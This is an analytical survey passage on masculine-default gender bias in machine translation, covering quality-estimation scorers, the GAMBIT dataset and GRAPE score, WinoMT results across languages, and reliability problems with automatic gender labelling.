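Debiasing had little effect on gender entropy for "they", which rose by 0.01 to 0.03. Its effect on translations of "mechanic" varied greatly between languages. With "she", feminine translations rose from 43 to 55 of 128 in Spanish and from 72 to all 128 in Ukrainian. With "they", the debiased models still produced only male mechanics in Spanish, French and Russian, but in Ukrainian debiasing reversed the bias, and every mechanic became a woman. Over the whole test, masculine nouns fell by 8.41% in Ukrainian and by 0.88% to 2.49% in the other languages.

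The sampling method limits what these results show about the models' probabilities. The researchers used epsilon sampling, which keeps unlikely words out of the output by excluding every token below a chosen probability. The published version, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026), gives the cut-off as 0.2, so a feminine article with a probability of 15% could never appear. Without the cut-off, 128 masculine translations of "mechanic" in a row would suggest a feminine probability below about 2%, but with it the probability could be anything below 20%.

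But search can't be the whole explanation. For a doctor at 70% masculine and 30% feminine, sampling instead of search would make three translations in ten feminine, so search accounts for the fixed gender. For the mechanic, the probabilities are so one-sided that sampling would still produce a man at least four times in five. Most of that fixed gender comes from the model's preference.

### How quality scores can pass on a preference

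Some systems generate many candidate translations, score each one automatically and return the one with the highest score. The scores come from quality estimation, in which a model rates a translation against the source sentence without a human reference translation. If that model scores masculine forms higher, the system may return them more often.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven scorers on pairs of human translations that differed only in their gendered words. Seven were neural models trained for quality estimation, including several versions of CometKiwi, and four were language models prompted to give a score. When the English left the gender open, both translations in a pair were equally good and should have received the same score. For most scorers and languages, the feminine translation scored significantly lower than the masculine one.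 Most scorers also gave gender-neutral translations lower scores than gendered ones.

A ratio close to 1 does not always mean that a scorer is fair. Mistral 7B, a small language model, had a ratio of 0.9961 because its scores barely depended on gender. Even when another sentence revealed the person's gender, it gave the right and wrong translations the same score 85% of the time.

Scorers also made mistakes when the gender was clear. When the same sentence contained a gender cue, CometKiwi 22 did not score the correct translation higher in 11% of cases, and its error rate was 1.7 times as high for women as for men. The largest CometKiwi model made this error in 7% of cases, and its error rate was slightly lower for women.

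Developers use quality scores to remove bad translations from training text, and applying a threshold can turn small differences in scores into larger effects. Zaranis and colleagues simulated this filtering with the largest CometKiwi model on ambiguous English-Italian sentences. A threshold of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the equally good feminine ones. Those rates would reduce the earlier invented example of 900 masculine and 100 feminine translations of "doctor" to 675 and 63. The masculine share would rise from 90% to 91.5%, and a model trained on the filtered text would learn the higher share.

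The effect on the choice between candidates was less clear. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct translate ambiguous sentences into six languages, generating 50 candidates for each by epsilon sampling with a much lower cut-off of 0.02. They measured the gender gap by subtracting matches with the masculine human translation from matches with the feminine one, so a gap of 0 means balance.

| Method | Gender gap |
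|---|---|
| Greedy search | −45.67 |
| Best of 50 according to CometKiwi 22 | −46.84 |
| Best of 50 according to the largest CometKiwi | −43.47 |

Zaranis and colleagues conclude that a biased scorer can increase the gap and a fairer one can reduce it. But the changes are small compared with the gap under greedy search. The largest CometKiwi also reduced the gap, even though it had the stronger masculine preference of the two scorers on ambiguous pairs. One possible reason is that the 50 sampled candidates differ in much more than gender, so other differences in wording often determine which one the scorer picks.

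Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, tried to correct the scores. Their system uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to look for gender cues in the source and rewrite the translation in the other possible genders. An ordinary scorer rates all the versions, and the language model gives its own rating after considering them together. The final score is a weighted average of the two ratings for the original translation:

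$$q_{\text{final}} = w\,q_{\text{LLM}} + (1-w)\,q_{\text{scorer}}, \qquad w = \frac{B}{1+B}$$

For an ambiguous source, *B* is five times the difference between the scorer's highest and lowest ratings. Suppose the scorer gives the masculine version 0.84, the feminine version 0.80 and a neutral version a rating in between. Then *B* is 0.2 and *w* is about 0.17. If the language model rates the masculine and feminine versions equally, their final scores differ by 0.033 instead of 0.04. The language model's influence grows with the scorer's apparent bias, so a small bias gets only a small correction.

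The table gives the ratio of feminine to masculine scores for ambiguous sentences. The ratios for the first three languages come from a different test set than those for the last three.

| Scorer | Spanish | French | Italian | Arabic | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.9832 | 0.9783 | 0.9791 | 0.9851 | 0.9937 | 0.9909 |
| CometKiwi 22 with FairQE | 0.9947 | 0.9857 | 0.9917 | 0.9938 | 0.9993 | 0.9965 |
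| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.9398 | 0.9028 | 0.9261 | 0.9841 | 0.9906 | 0.9840 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.9804 | 0.9714 | 0.9782 | 0.9623 | 0.9911 | 0.9945 |
| MetricX 24 L with FairQE | 0.9876 | 0.9731 | 0.9881 | 0.9650 | 0.9954 | 0.9956 |

FairQE brought every ratio closer to 1. It helped neutral translations less, and CometKiwi 22 still scored them below gendered ones in all three languages tested. In Spanish, the ratio of neutral to gendered scores rose only from 0.9689 to 0.9693. When the English revealed the gender, the correct Hindi translation scored higher in 74.0% of pairs, up from 55.3%. The correction also improved CometKiwi 22's agreement with human ratings of ordinary English-German translations, from 0.743 to 0.812 on a combined measure.

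Even if masculine and feminine translations score equally well, the output will contain more men than women when most of the candidates are masculine. If 40 of 50 candidates make the doctor a man and gender doesn't affect the scores, the winner will be masculine about 80% of the time, much as if the system had picked a candidate at random. If all 50 candidates make a mechanic a man, the output will be masculine however they are scored.

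## Measuring the preference across occupations

Most tests described so far cover fewer than a hundred occupations, usually in single sentences that follow a pattern. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built a dataset called GAMBIT to see how systems treat ambiguous nouns across the whole labour market. It contains 9,805 English texts, each about a worker whose gender the text doesn't reveal. The texts cover all 436 occupations in ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's classification of jobs.

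ISCO-08 gives each occupation a four-digit code. The first digit stands for a broad group, such as professionals (2), and each further digit narrows it. Health professionals are 22, nurses and midwives 222, and nursing professionals 2221. The codes let researchers group job titles with nearly the same meaning and match them with official employment figures.

### Writing the texts and labelling the translations

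Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues searched more than 250,000 real texts but found usable examples for only 43 of the 436 occupations, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write the texts instead. In each prompt, they gave the model a job title and asked for a short story, news report, statement, conversation or presentation that left the worker's gender unclear and mentioned no other occupation. The statements average about 21 words and the presentations 118. Experts with doctorates in gender studies, social policy or sociology then checked the texts and discarded any that were not fluent or that revealed the worker's gender. The finished dataset averages 22.5 texts per occupation.

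Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek: Google Translate, two sizes of NLLB, M2M100, EuroLLM (a small language model for European languages) and Claude 3.5 itself.

Claude also labelled the results by listing the occupations in each translation, defining them, and marking each one as masculine, feminine or unclear. Two automatic checks removed occupations that Claude had invented. The job title had to appear in the translation, and the definition had to resemble one in ISCO-08.

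To test the labelling, the researchers had Claude write 29,415 texts with known labels in each language, and reviewed about a fifth of them by hand. Claude identified both the occupation and its gender correctly in 98.3% of the French texts and 99.5% of the Greek ones. Claude may be less accurate on real translations, because a machine translation can use a masculine noun and a feminine adjective for the same person, which a text written directly in French rarely does.

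### The GRAPE score

The researchers measure bias with a score called GRAPE, short for Gender Ratio Probabilities. It compares how often a system uses a gender with how often a chosen reference would lead one to expect it:

$$\text{GRAPE}_g = \frac{p_g - p_g^{\text{ref}}}{p_g^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here *g* is masculine or feminine, *p_g* is the share of translations with that gender among the system's translations that specify one, and *p_g^ref* is the reference share. A score of 0 means the two shares are equal, 1 means the system's share is twice the reference share, and −1 means the system never uses that gender.

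The reference can be an equal split or the real shares of men and women. With an equal split, *p_g^ref* is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2*p_g* − 1. A masculine score of 0.92 therefore means that *p_g* is 1.92 / 2 = 0.96, so 96% of the gendered translations are masculine. The feminine score is then −0.92.

Scores are harder to compare when employment figures are the reference, because the highest possible score, 1/*p_g^ref* − 1, rises as the reference share falls. It is 1 when the share is 50%, 9 when it is 10% and 99 when it is 1%. This affects the scores in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, which applied GRAPE to translations from Basque. The table shows four of the occupations with the highest masculine scores in Spanish. The last two columns follow from the formula.

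| Occupation | Men in the job | Masculine score | Highest possible score | Masculine translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 3.5% | 23.4 | 27.6 | 85% |
| Tailor | 7.3% | 12.4 | 12.7 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 10.7% | 7.7 | 8.3 | 93% |
| Hairdresser | 13.8% | 5.9 | 6.2 | 95% |

Housekeepers have by far the highest score, although the systems made them masculine less often than the other three. Their score is high because so few housekeepers in the Basque Country are men. (A fifth occupation, cashier, has a score slightly above the possible maximum, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

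The formula has the opposite effect on feminine scores for jobs done mostly by women. Nurses had a feminine score of only 0.18 in Spanish, which counts as very weak overrepresentation in the Basque study. But if 85% of nurses were women, a system that translated every nurse as feminine would also score 0.18.

### Results by system

The table gives GAMBIT's masculine scores. The percentages in brackets are the masculine shares that correspond to the scores against an equal split.

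| System | French, equal split | Greek, equal split | French, employment | Greek, employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 0.92 (96%) | 0.91 (95.5%) | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.66 (83%) | 0.58 (79%) | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| M2M100 | 0.94 (97%) | 0.95 (97.5%) | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| EuroLLM | 0.86 (93%) | 0.78 (89%) | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Google Translate | 0.92 (96%) | 0.97 (98.5%) | 0.89 | 0.72 |
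| Claude 3.5 | 0.87 (93.5%) | 0.92 (96%) | 0.83 | 0.67 |

All six systems used the masculine for most workers, and only the larger NLLB model used the feminine in more than about a tenth of its translations. The smaller NLLB model was distilled, or trained to imitate a larger model, so size may not be the only reason the two NLLB models differ.

The employment figures come from the European Union's labour force survey for France and Greece between 2011 and 2023. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues conclude that most systems use the masculine nearly twice as often as expected from these figures. That is true of French, but for Greek the ratio is mostly between 1.6 and 1.7.

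Both ratios may be too high. The scores imply reference shares of about 51% men for France and 57% for Greece, which look like men's shares of the whole workforce. But GAMBIT gives small occupations about as much weight as large ones, and men's share of the average occupation can differ a lot from their share of all workers. In the American figures that Prates and colleagues used, men made up 64% of the average occupation. With that share as the reference, Google Translate's French score would be 0.50 instead of 0.89.

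The systems were also very consistent within each occupation. On average, 374 of the 436 occupations received one gender in more than 80% of their texts, and 293 received the same gender in all of them. Only about 30 had between 30% and 70% of each gender. The number above 80% ranged from 285 for the larger NLLB model to 427 for Google Translate, both in Greek. (Google Translate's French count, 321, seems too low. If the other 115 occupations were each at most 80% masculine, the overall share could hardly reach 96%.)

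The kind of text, whether story, news report or conversation, made little difference to the gender. If a system chose the gender at random for each text, with a 90% chance of the masculine, only about one occupation in ten would have the same gender in all of its 22 or so texts. In GAMBIT, two-thirds did. But as the comparison of decoding methods showed, a system that always returns its more probable translation can be this consistent even if it favours the masculine only moderately. GAMBIT records only the output, so it can't show how strong the underlying preference is.

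### Which occupations become feminine

In both languages, nearly every system gave mostly feminine translations for a few occupations, including midwives, nurses, and supervisors of cleaning and housekeeping staff. Translations were masculine for miners, house builders and judges, and also for visual artists and high school teachers, whom people don't strongly associate with either gender.

The feminine translations of "midwife" partly reflect French vocabulary, not just stereotype. The usual word is *sage-femme*, literally "wise woman", and speakers use it for men in the job too.

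To test the influence of stereotypes more systematically, the researchers used Eva Shinar's 1975 ratings of 129 occupations on a scale from 1 (most masculine) to 7 (most feminine). They matched the ratings to 97 ISCO-08 occupations and formed three groups: masculine (below 2.5), neutral (3 to 5) and feminine (above 5.5). The table compares the masculine scores with an equal split.

| System | French, masculine jobs | French, neutral jobs | French, feminine jobs | Greek, masculine jobs | Greek, neutral jobs | Greek, feminine jobs |
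|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 600 million | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.19 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| M2M100 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| EuroLLM | 0.95 | 0.87 | −0.09 | 0.92 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Google Translate | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | −0.23 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.04 |

The systems treated neutral jobs almost exactly like masculine ones. If they had followed only stereotypes, neutral jobs would have scored near 0, so the masculine default must account for most of the masculine translations of these jobs. An association with women counteracts the default but seldom reverses it by much. Even Claude's French translations, the most feminine in the table, were 38% to 39% masculine for jobs associated with women. Google Translate's Greek translations were 73% masculine for these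 jobs.

A group with a score near 0 probably combines some jobs that the system almost always translates as feminine with others that it almost always translates as masculine, because very few occupations had balanced output. The score doesn't mean that the system alternates between *infirmier* and *infirmière* for "nurse".

### Employment figures and stereotypes

Secretaries are the clearest case of a mismatch between the translations and the labour market. In 2023, more than 90% of administrative and specialised secretaries in France were women, yet most systems used the masculine for them in over 80% of the French texts. That rate is at least eight times men's share of these jobs, which gives a masculine score above 7.

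Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues correlated each system's feminine share with the share of women in an occupation and with the 1975 ratings, using 59 groups of occupations for which they had both. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| System | French, employment | French, stereotypes | Greek, employment | Greek, stereotypes |
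|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 600 million | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| M2M100 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| EuroLLM | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Google Translate | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The correlation with stereotypes was higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons and equal in the other. The researchers take this as a sign that systems follow stereotypes more than real employment. But most of the differences are 0.1 or less, and all twelve comparisons use the same 59 groups, so they are not independent.

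The age of the ratings makes the result harder to interpret. People who rated jobs in 1975 had seen who did those jobs, so their answers partly describe the labour market of the 1970s. The systems may follow stereotypes, or they may have learned from older texts that accurately described who did these jobs. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues note that the outputs resemble employment patterns from decades ago. New ratings from French and Greek speakers, like those in the Hungarian survey that Farkas and Németh used, would help separate the two explanations.

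A high correlation also doesn't mean that the overall balance is right. EuroLLM had the highest correlations with employment, but it used the masculine in 93% of its gendered French translations. The correlation can be high whenever the feminine share of translations rises and falls with the share of women across occupations, even if the feminine share is far too low overall.

### Ambiguous people in ordinary sentences

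GAMBIT's texts are artificial, and each is about a worker. Rescigno and colleagues instead applied their *ConGA* guidelines to English sentences from TED talks and two Italian translations of each. A linguist marked every English word that referred to a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. Of 1,559 such words, 909 were ambiguous, 356 masculine and 294 feminine. The sentences come from a test set for gender in translation, so ambiguity may be more or less common in other text.

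Many of the ambiguous words are pronouns such as "I" and "you". An Italian adjective or participle then shows the gender, and the sentence does not have to mention an occupation.

The linguist numbered the people in each sentence so that a script could compare each person's gender in English and Italian. The table shows the results for TowerLLM and mBART.

| English | Italian | TowerLLM | mBART |
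|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Woman | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Woman | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Man | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Man | Feminine | 0 | 2 |
| No match between the languages | | 488 | 493 |

When TowerLLM and mBART gave an ambiguous person a gender, they chose the masculine in 86% and 88% of cases. These figures are similar to GAMBIT's, so the masculine default is not limited to occupations or to texts written by a language model. The two systems had almost the same default even though mBART translated women as men three times as often as TowerLLM did. A system can evidently get better at following gender cues and still choose the masculine almost as often when there are none.

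The last row is the largest. Italian often omits the subject pronoun, and many of its adjectives have one form for both genders, so a translation can easily leave a person's gender unspecified. The 86% therefore applies only to translations in which a gender appears.

Some of the masculine forms are also standard Italian. In one English sentence, "they", a group of unstated gender, "were completely convinced" of a man's guilt, and both systems used the masculine plural *convinti*. The *ConGA* guidelines count this as bias because they don't accept the masculine as neutral, but few Italian editors would correct it. The counts combine such plurals with singular masculine forms, which are harder to defend as generic. They also depend on one linguist's judgement, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed.

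### How reliable are the gender labels?

GAMBIT uses a language model as the judge to avoid the cost of human annotation, but language models can make systematic errors at this task. In *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, label the gender of the occupation in 1,000 Italian translations. The model agreed with a human linguist in 90% to 92% of cases, about as often as WinoMT's automatic method did.

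Most of Qwen's errors involved nouns that don't show a gender, such as *l'assistente* ("the assistant"). The model tended to label them masculine or feminine, sometimes with an invented grammatical justification. One was that *l'* stands for *la*, and another was that nouns ending in *-e* are typically feminine. Adding examples of all three labels to the prompt helped only slightly.

Claude 3.5 did much better on GAMBIT's validation texts, so its errors are probably rarer. If it makes the same kind of error, some translations that left the gender open count as gendered, and Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues' estimate that systems preserved the ambiguity in fewer than 15% of cases would be too low.

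Automatic labelling can also make a bad translation look like a biased one. In the Basque study, one of the highest feminine scores was for *ertzain*, which means a Basque police officer. The translation model MADLAD-400 often translated the word as *la Ertzaintza*, the grammatically feminine name of the Basque police force.

The method also assumes that the noun's grammatical gender reveals the person's gender, but this isn't true in some languages. A follow-up dataset, GAMBIT+, contains pairs of translations meant to differ only in the gender of the occupation term and the words that agree with it. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) objects that such pairs are rarely possible in Icelandic. Of 394 Icelandic occupation terms in an earlier study, 381 were masculine, and masculine terms are also correct for women. A high masculine score would therefore reveal little about whether an Icelandic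 translation describes a man or a woman.

Finally, GRAPE has only two genders. A system that used natural neutral wording for half of the texts and masculine forms for the rest would get the same score as one that used masculine forms for all of them. The labour statistics have no third category either, so the score can't measure how well a system represents non-binary people.

### Tests of newer models

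All six systems in the GAMBIT study are versions from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 studies of English-Italian translation by Manna and colleagues and by Rescigno and colleagues also used older open models. As of early December 2026, no comparable test of ambiguous English nouns seems to exist for models released in 2026. GAMBIT is public, so repeating the study with them would be fairly easy.

The closest available evidence is the Basque study, published in March 2026, which tested systems including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, all from 2025. Its researchers translated WinoMT into Basque, which removed the gendered pronouns, and corrected the translation by hand. They then had 15 systems translate the 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish, and 14 of them also translate the sentences into French. Every system favoured the masculine in each language it was tested on.

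The newer general models differed in how closely they followed Basque employment figures. For Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.26 for DeepSeek and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.39 for Google Translate. Claude 3.5's correlations in the GAMBIT study were much higher than Claude Sonnet 4's here, but the two studies used different occupations, source languages and labour statistics, so the difference doesn't show that the newer model is worse. The researchers ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. More reasoning might have changed its choices, although a sentence with no gender cue contains no information from which to infer gender.

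A model's behaviour in English poorly predicts how it will translate. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open language model, write English stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't give. Except in heavily male jobs, the workers were women more often than American employment figures would suggest. Each stage of training after the first increased this tendency, and by the last stage the odds of a female worker were 3.14 times those of the original model. If the original model made half the workers in an occupation women, that increase would raise the share to 76%.

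The texts used for instruction tuning don't readily explain the change. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations in the experiment appeared mainly with men.

One likely reason for the contrast with translation is that an English story shows a worker's gender through names and pronouns, while a Spanish or French translation needs a gendered noun. Masculine generics add to the masculine nouns in training text, but they have no equivalent in an English story about "Sarah". The same model might therefore write about female doctors in English and still translate "the doctor" as *el médico*. Testing this would require giving one model both tasks, which Gadhia and colleagues didn't do. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) gives some support for a difference between languages. It found a male skew when models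 generated media in local languages, even though their direct answers matched each country's gender patterns.

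## How the preference varies between target languages

A model that translates "nurse" into French as the feminine *infirmière* may have learned something about nurses in general or only about that French word. A general preference should also produce feminine translations in Greek, German and Spanish, while separate preferences for each language should vary with that language's job titles and texts.

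### The same model in French and Greek

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had all six systems in their study translate the same GAMBIT texts into French and Greek. For each system, they correlated the occupations' gender shares in French with those in Greek. The average correlation was 0.757, so a system's gender shares in French account for a little over half of the variation in its Greek ones.

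The last two columns of the table give the average of each system's within-language correlations with the other five systems.

| System | Its French with its own Greek | Its French with other systems' French | Its Greek with other systems' Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| NLLB, 600 million | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| M2M100 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| EuroLLM | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
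| Google Translate | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues offer two explanations for the high correlations between languages. A model may represent "nurse" in much the same way whatever the target language, and attach a gender to that shared representation. Or French and Greek speakers may have similar habits, which a model would learn separately from each language's texts.

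The second explanation can't be complete if the habits are the same for every model. If they were, two systems' French translations should match at least as well as one system's French and Greek translations, but for every system in the table, the French and Greek translations match better. Something specific to the model therefore matters, but it need not be a shared representation. Each developer chooses its own training text, often from the same sources in many languages, so a collection with many translated parliamentary debates, for example, could teach a model similar habits in French and Greek. Comparing a multilingual model with two separate models, one trained only on English-French and the other only on English-Greek, would help separate these possibilities.

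The larger NLLB model had the lowest correlation, 0.478, and the weakest masculine default. The researchers suggest that it handles gender in a more language-specific way. But it agreed even less with the other systems, so its choices may just be less regular. The smaller NLLB model covers the same 200 languages and had a correlation of 0.856, so training on many languages doesn't by itself determine how similar the preferences are.

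Two languages can correlate highly even if one has fewer feminine translations throughout, because the order of the occupations can still be similar. In jobs that people associate with women, Google Translate used the masculine about 55% of the time in French and 73% in Greek.

Evidence from outside translation is mixed. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) used 16 items about emotionality to examine how the language of the prompt affects which items language models associate more with women than with men. Claude's ranking of the items in English correlated strongly with its ranking in Japanese (0.83) but weakly with its ranking in Korean (0.26), though the Korean figure is very imprecise because there were so few items.

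### WinoMT results for eight languages

The original WinoMT study of 2019 was the first large comparison of target languages. Its test sentences include a pronoun that reveals the person's gender. Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems, two of which appear in the table. The gender gap is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. The F1 score for women combines the share of women whom the system translates correctly with the share of its feminine translations that are correct, and the score for men is calculated the same way. The stereotype gap is the score for stereotypical sentences minus the score for anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues describe it as another difference in F1, but Kappl found that their published code uses accuracy.

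| Target language | Google: accuracy | Google: gender gap | Google: stereotype gap | Microsoft: accuracy | Microsoft: gender gap | Microsoft: stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 23.2 |
| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 44.7 | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 11.4 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 8.5 |
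| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 43.6 | 10.8 | 41.3 | 46.9 | 11.8 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 14.9 | 32.9 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 43.7 | 16.1 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 13.4 |
| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

Three of the four systems were most accurate in German, which Stanovsky and colleagues attribute to German's similarity to English. They suggest that the advantage for men arises because more men appear in the training text. Neither explanation accounts for the differences between systems. Google was most accurate in French, at 63.6%, but Microsoft's accuracy in French was only 44.7%. In German, accuracy ranged from 48.6% for SYSTRAN to 74.1% for Microsoft.

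The two gaps have to be read together because a system that used masculine forms for everyone would get half of each set right, giving it a stereotype gap of 0 but a gender gap of 67. Russian and Ukrainian are closest to this pattern, so their small stereotype gaps reflect a strong masculine default rather than fair treatment. Microsoft's German translations have no gender gap but a stereotype gap of 30.2.

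Related languages can also differ. Google's Hebrew translations had a small gender gap and a very large stereotype gap, while its translations into Arabic, also a Semitic language, had the reverse. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers identified feminine Arabic nouns by a single letter, the *ta marbuta*. If their program matched "doctor" with the wrong Arabic word, that word would often lack the letter and presumably count as masculine.

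These systems are long out of date, but Kappl found a similar ranking in a 2025 test in which the German source noun itself shows the person's gender. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Target language | Google Translate | SYSTRAN | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 66.8 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| French | 64.2 | 80.6 | 89.4 |
| Italian | 52.0 | 70.9 | 75.5 |
| Hebrew | 64.5 | 44.6 | 78.1 |
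| Arabic | 55.2 | 51.5 | 83.3 |
| Ukrainian | 46.5 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Russian | 42.7 | 37.0 | 55.4 |

Kappl thinks SYSTRAN did well in the Romance languages because it combines statistics with hand-written grammar rules. SYSTRAN also lost fewer points to cases where the scoring program couldn't find the noun in the translation.

All three systems did worst in Russian, and Ukrainian was next for Google Translate and GPT-4o-mini. Difficulty working out whom a pronoun refers to can't explain this, since the German noun *die Managerin* can only refer to a woman. A third study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, reports a similar difference for OPUS-MT translating from English, with accuracy of 68% in Spanish and 64% in French but 49% in Russian and 45% in Ukrainian. However, all three studies used the same program to determine the gender of Russian and Ukrainian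 nouns.

### Job titles that confuse the scoring

The ordinary Russian word for "doctor", *врач* (*vrach*), is grammatically masculine. A feminine form, *врачиха* (*vrachikha*), exists but sounds rude, so Russian speakers use *врач* even for a doctor they know to be a woman. The verb may then be feminine, or every word may stay masculine. A program that checks only the noun will misclassify many such sentences.

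| Russian sentence | Meaning | Gender conveyed | If the program counts *врач* as masculine | If it counts *врач* as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Врач работает | The doctor is working | None | Masculine | Neutral |
| Врач устал | The doctor got tired | Male, or unspecified by convention | Masculine | Neutral |
| Врач устала | The doctor got tired | Female | Masculine | Neutral |

If the program uses the noun's dictionary gender, it reports a bias in the first sentence, which has none, and an error in the third, which is a correct translation for a woman. If it treats *врач* as neutral, it handles the first sentence correctly but misses the masculine verb in the second, so it needs to check the verb as well.

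This probably explains only part of the low Russian scores. In the 2019 study, native speakers who saw the whole sentence agreed with the program's labels more than 85% of the time in every language. If the program had wrongly marked 15% of Google's Russian translations as errors, the true accuracy would be about 53%, still well below French. But mistakes are harder to define in Russian, because using masculine forms throughout a sentence about a female doctor can be normal.

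*GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) tests for gender bias without job titles. It uses 1,000 English product reviews to see whether translation systems make the writer male or female in Russian and Serbian. In Russian, for example, "I bought" is *купил* for a man and *купила* for a woman. Most of the systems tested favoured a male writer, so the masculine default in these languages does not come only from nouns such as *врач*.

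Greek has a similar difficulty with titles such as *βουλευτής* ("member of parliament"), which is *ο βουλευτής* for a man and *η βουλευτής* for a woman. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues note that a separate feminine title, *βουλεύτρια*, is becoming more common. A model trained mainly on older text may still write *η βουλευτής*, which identifies a woman just as clearly, but a program that recognises only the new ending would not count it as feminine. Changes in usage can therefore affect the score even if the model's preference stays the same.

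A test can also contain feminine job titles that don't exist. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* examined the Icelandic part of GAMBIT+, which tests whether automatic quality scorers prefer masculine translations. Claude wrote the Icelandic pairs and invented some of the feminine job titles, including one for "writer". For "nuclear power plant operator", both versions use the same invented noun, and the feminine one adds "(fem.)". The two versions for "professor" differ only in using *Herra* ("Sir") or *Frú* ("Mrs."), forms of address that are rare in modern Icelandic. If a scorer gives the feminine versions lower marks, the cause may be bad Icelandic rather than gender.

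Some differences concern status rather than grammar. Kappl found that systems translated the German for "teacher" into Spanish as *maestra* for women and *profesor* for men. Both would pass a test that checks only gender, but *maestra* typically suggests a primary school teacher.

### Ambiguous sentences in Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch

Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, avoided most of these scoring problems by labelling the translations by hand. They chose 30 English words for occupations: ten held mostly by women in the United States, ten mostly by men, and ten fairly balanced. They put each word in a simple sentence such as "The assistant finished the work", then made 15 more versions by adding a different adjective, such as "clever", to each. Five of the adjectives are associated with women, five with men and five with neither. One more version of each simple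 sentence used "their work", for a total of 510 sentences.

DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM (9 billion parameters) translated the sentences in early 2025. For sentences without "their", on average 73.5% of translations were masculine in Spanish, 72.3% in Greek and 67.3% in German. Across the three languages, GPT-4o had the highest masculine share (76.7%) and EuroLLM the lowest (65.7%), partly because EuroLLM made more errors. These figures are lower than most of GAMBIT's, probably because women predominate in a third of the occupations.

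In Greek, German and Spanish, the systems used the masculine 87% to 93% of the time for male-dominated and balanced occupations, whatever the adjective. The differences between the languages must therefore come mostly from the ten female-dominated occupations. Among these, the systems were more likely to translate "dietitian" as masculine in Greek than in German, and less likely to translate "receptionist" as masculine in Spanish than in German. So the preference depends on the language for at least a few nouns. "Pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely, but the occupation mattered more than the adjective, as Farkas and Németh also found for translation from Hungarian into English.

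In Dutch, by contrast, between 60% and 75% of the translations were neutral, depending on the system. Most Dutch occupation nouns have no feminine form, and speakers use the existing form for men and women, as in English. Where a feminine form exists, it may mean something else. For example, *boerin*, from *boer* ("farmer"), usually suggests a farmer's wife. Hackenbuchner and colleagues counted a noun as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it as usable for any gender.

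The sentences with "their" suggest that the systems had a masculine preference in Dutch too, but that it was not visible in the nouns. "The hairdresser finished the work" can be translated into Dutch without a gendered word, but "The hairdresser finished their work" needs a possessive, and the systems often used *zijn* ("his"). The table gives percentages for the 30 Dutch translations of these sentences.

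| System | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Error |
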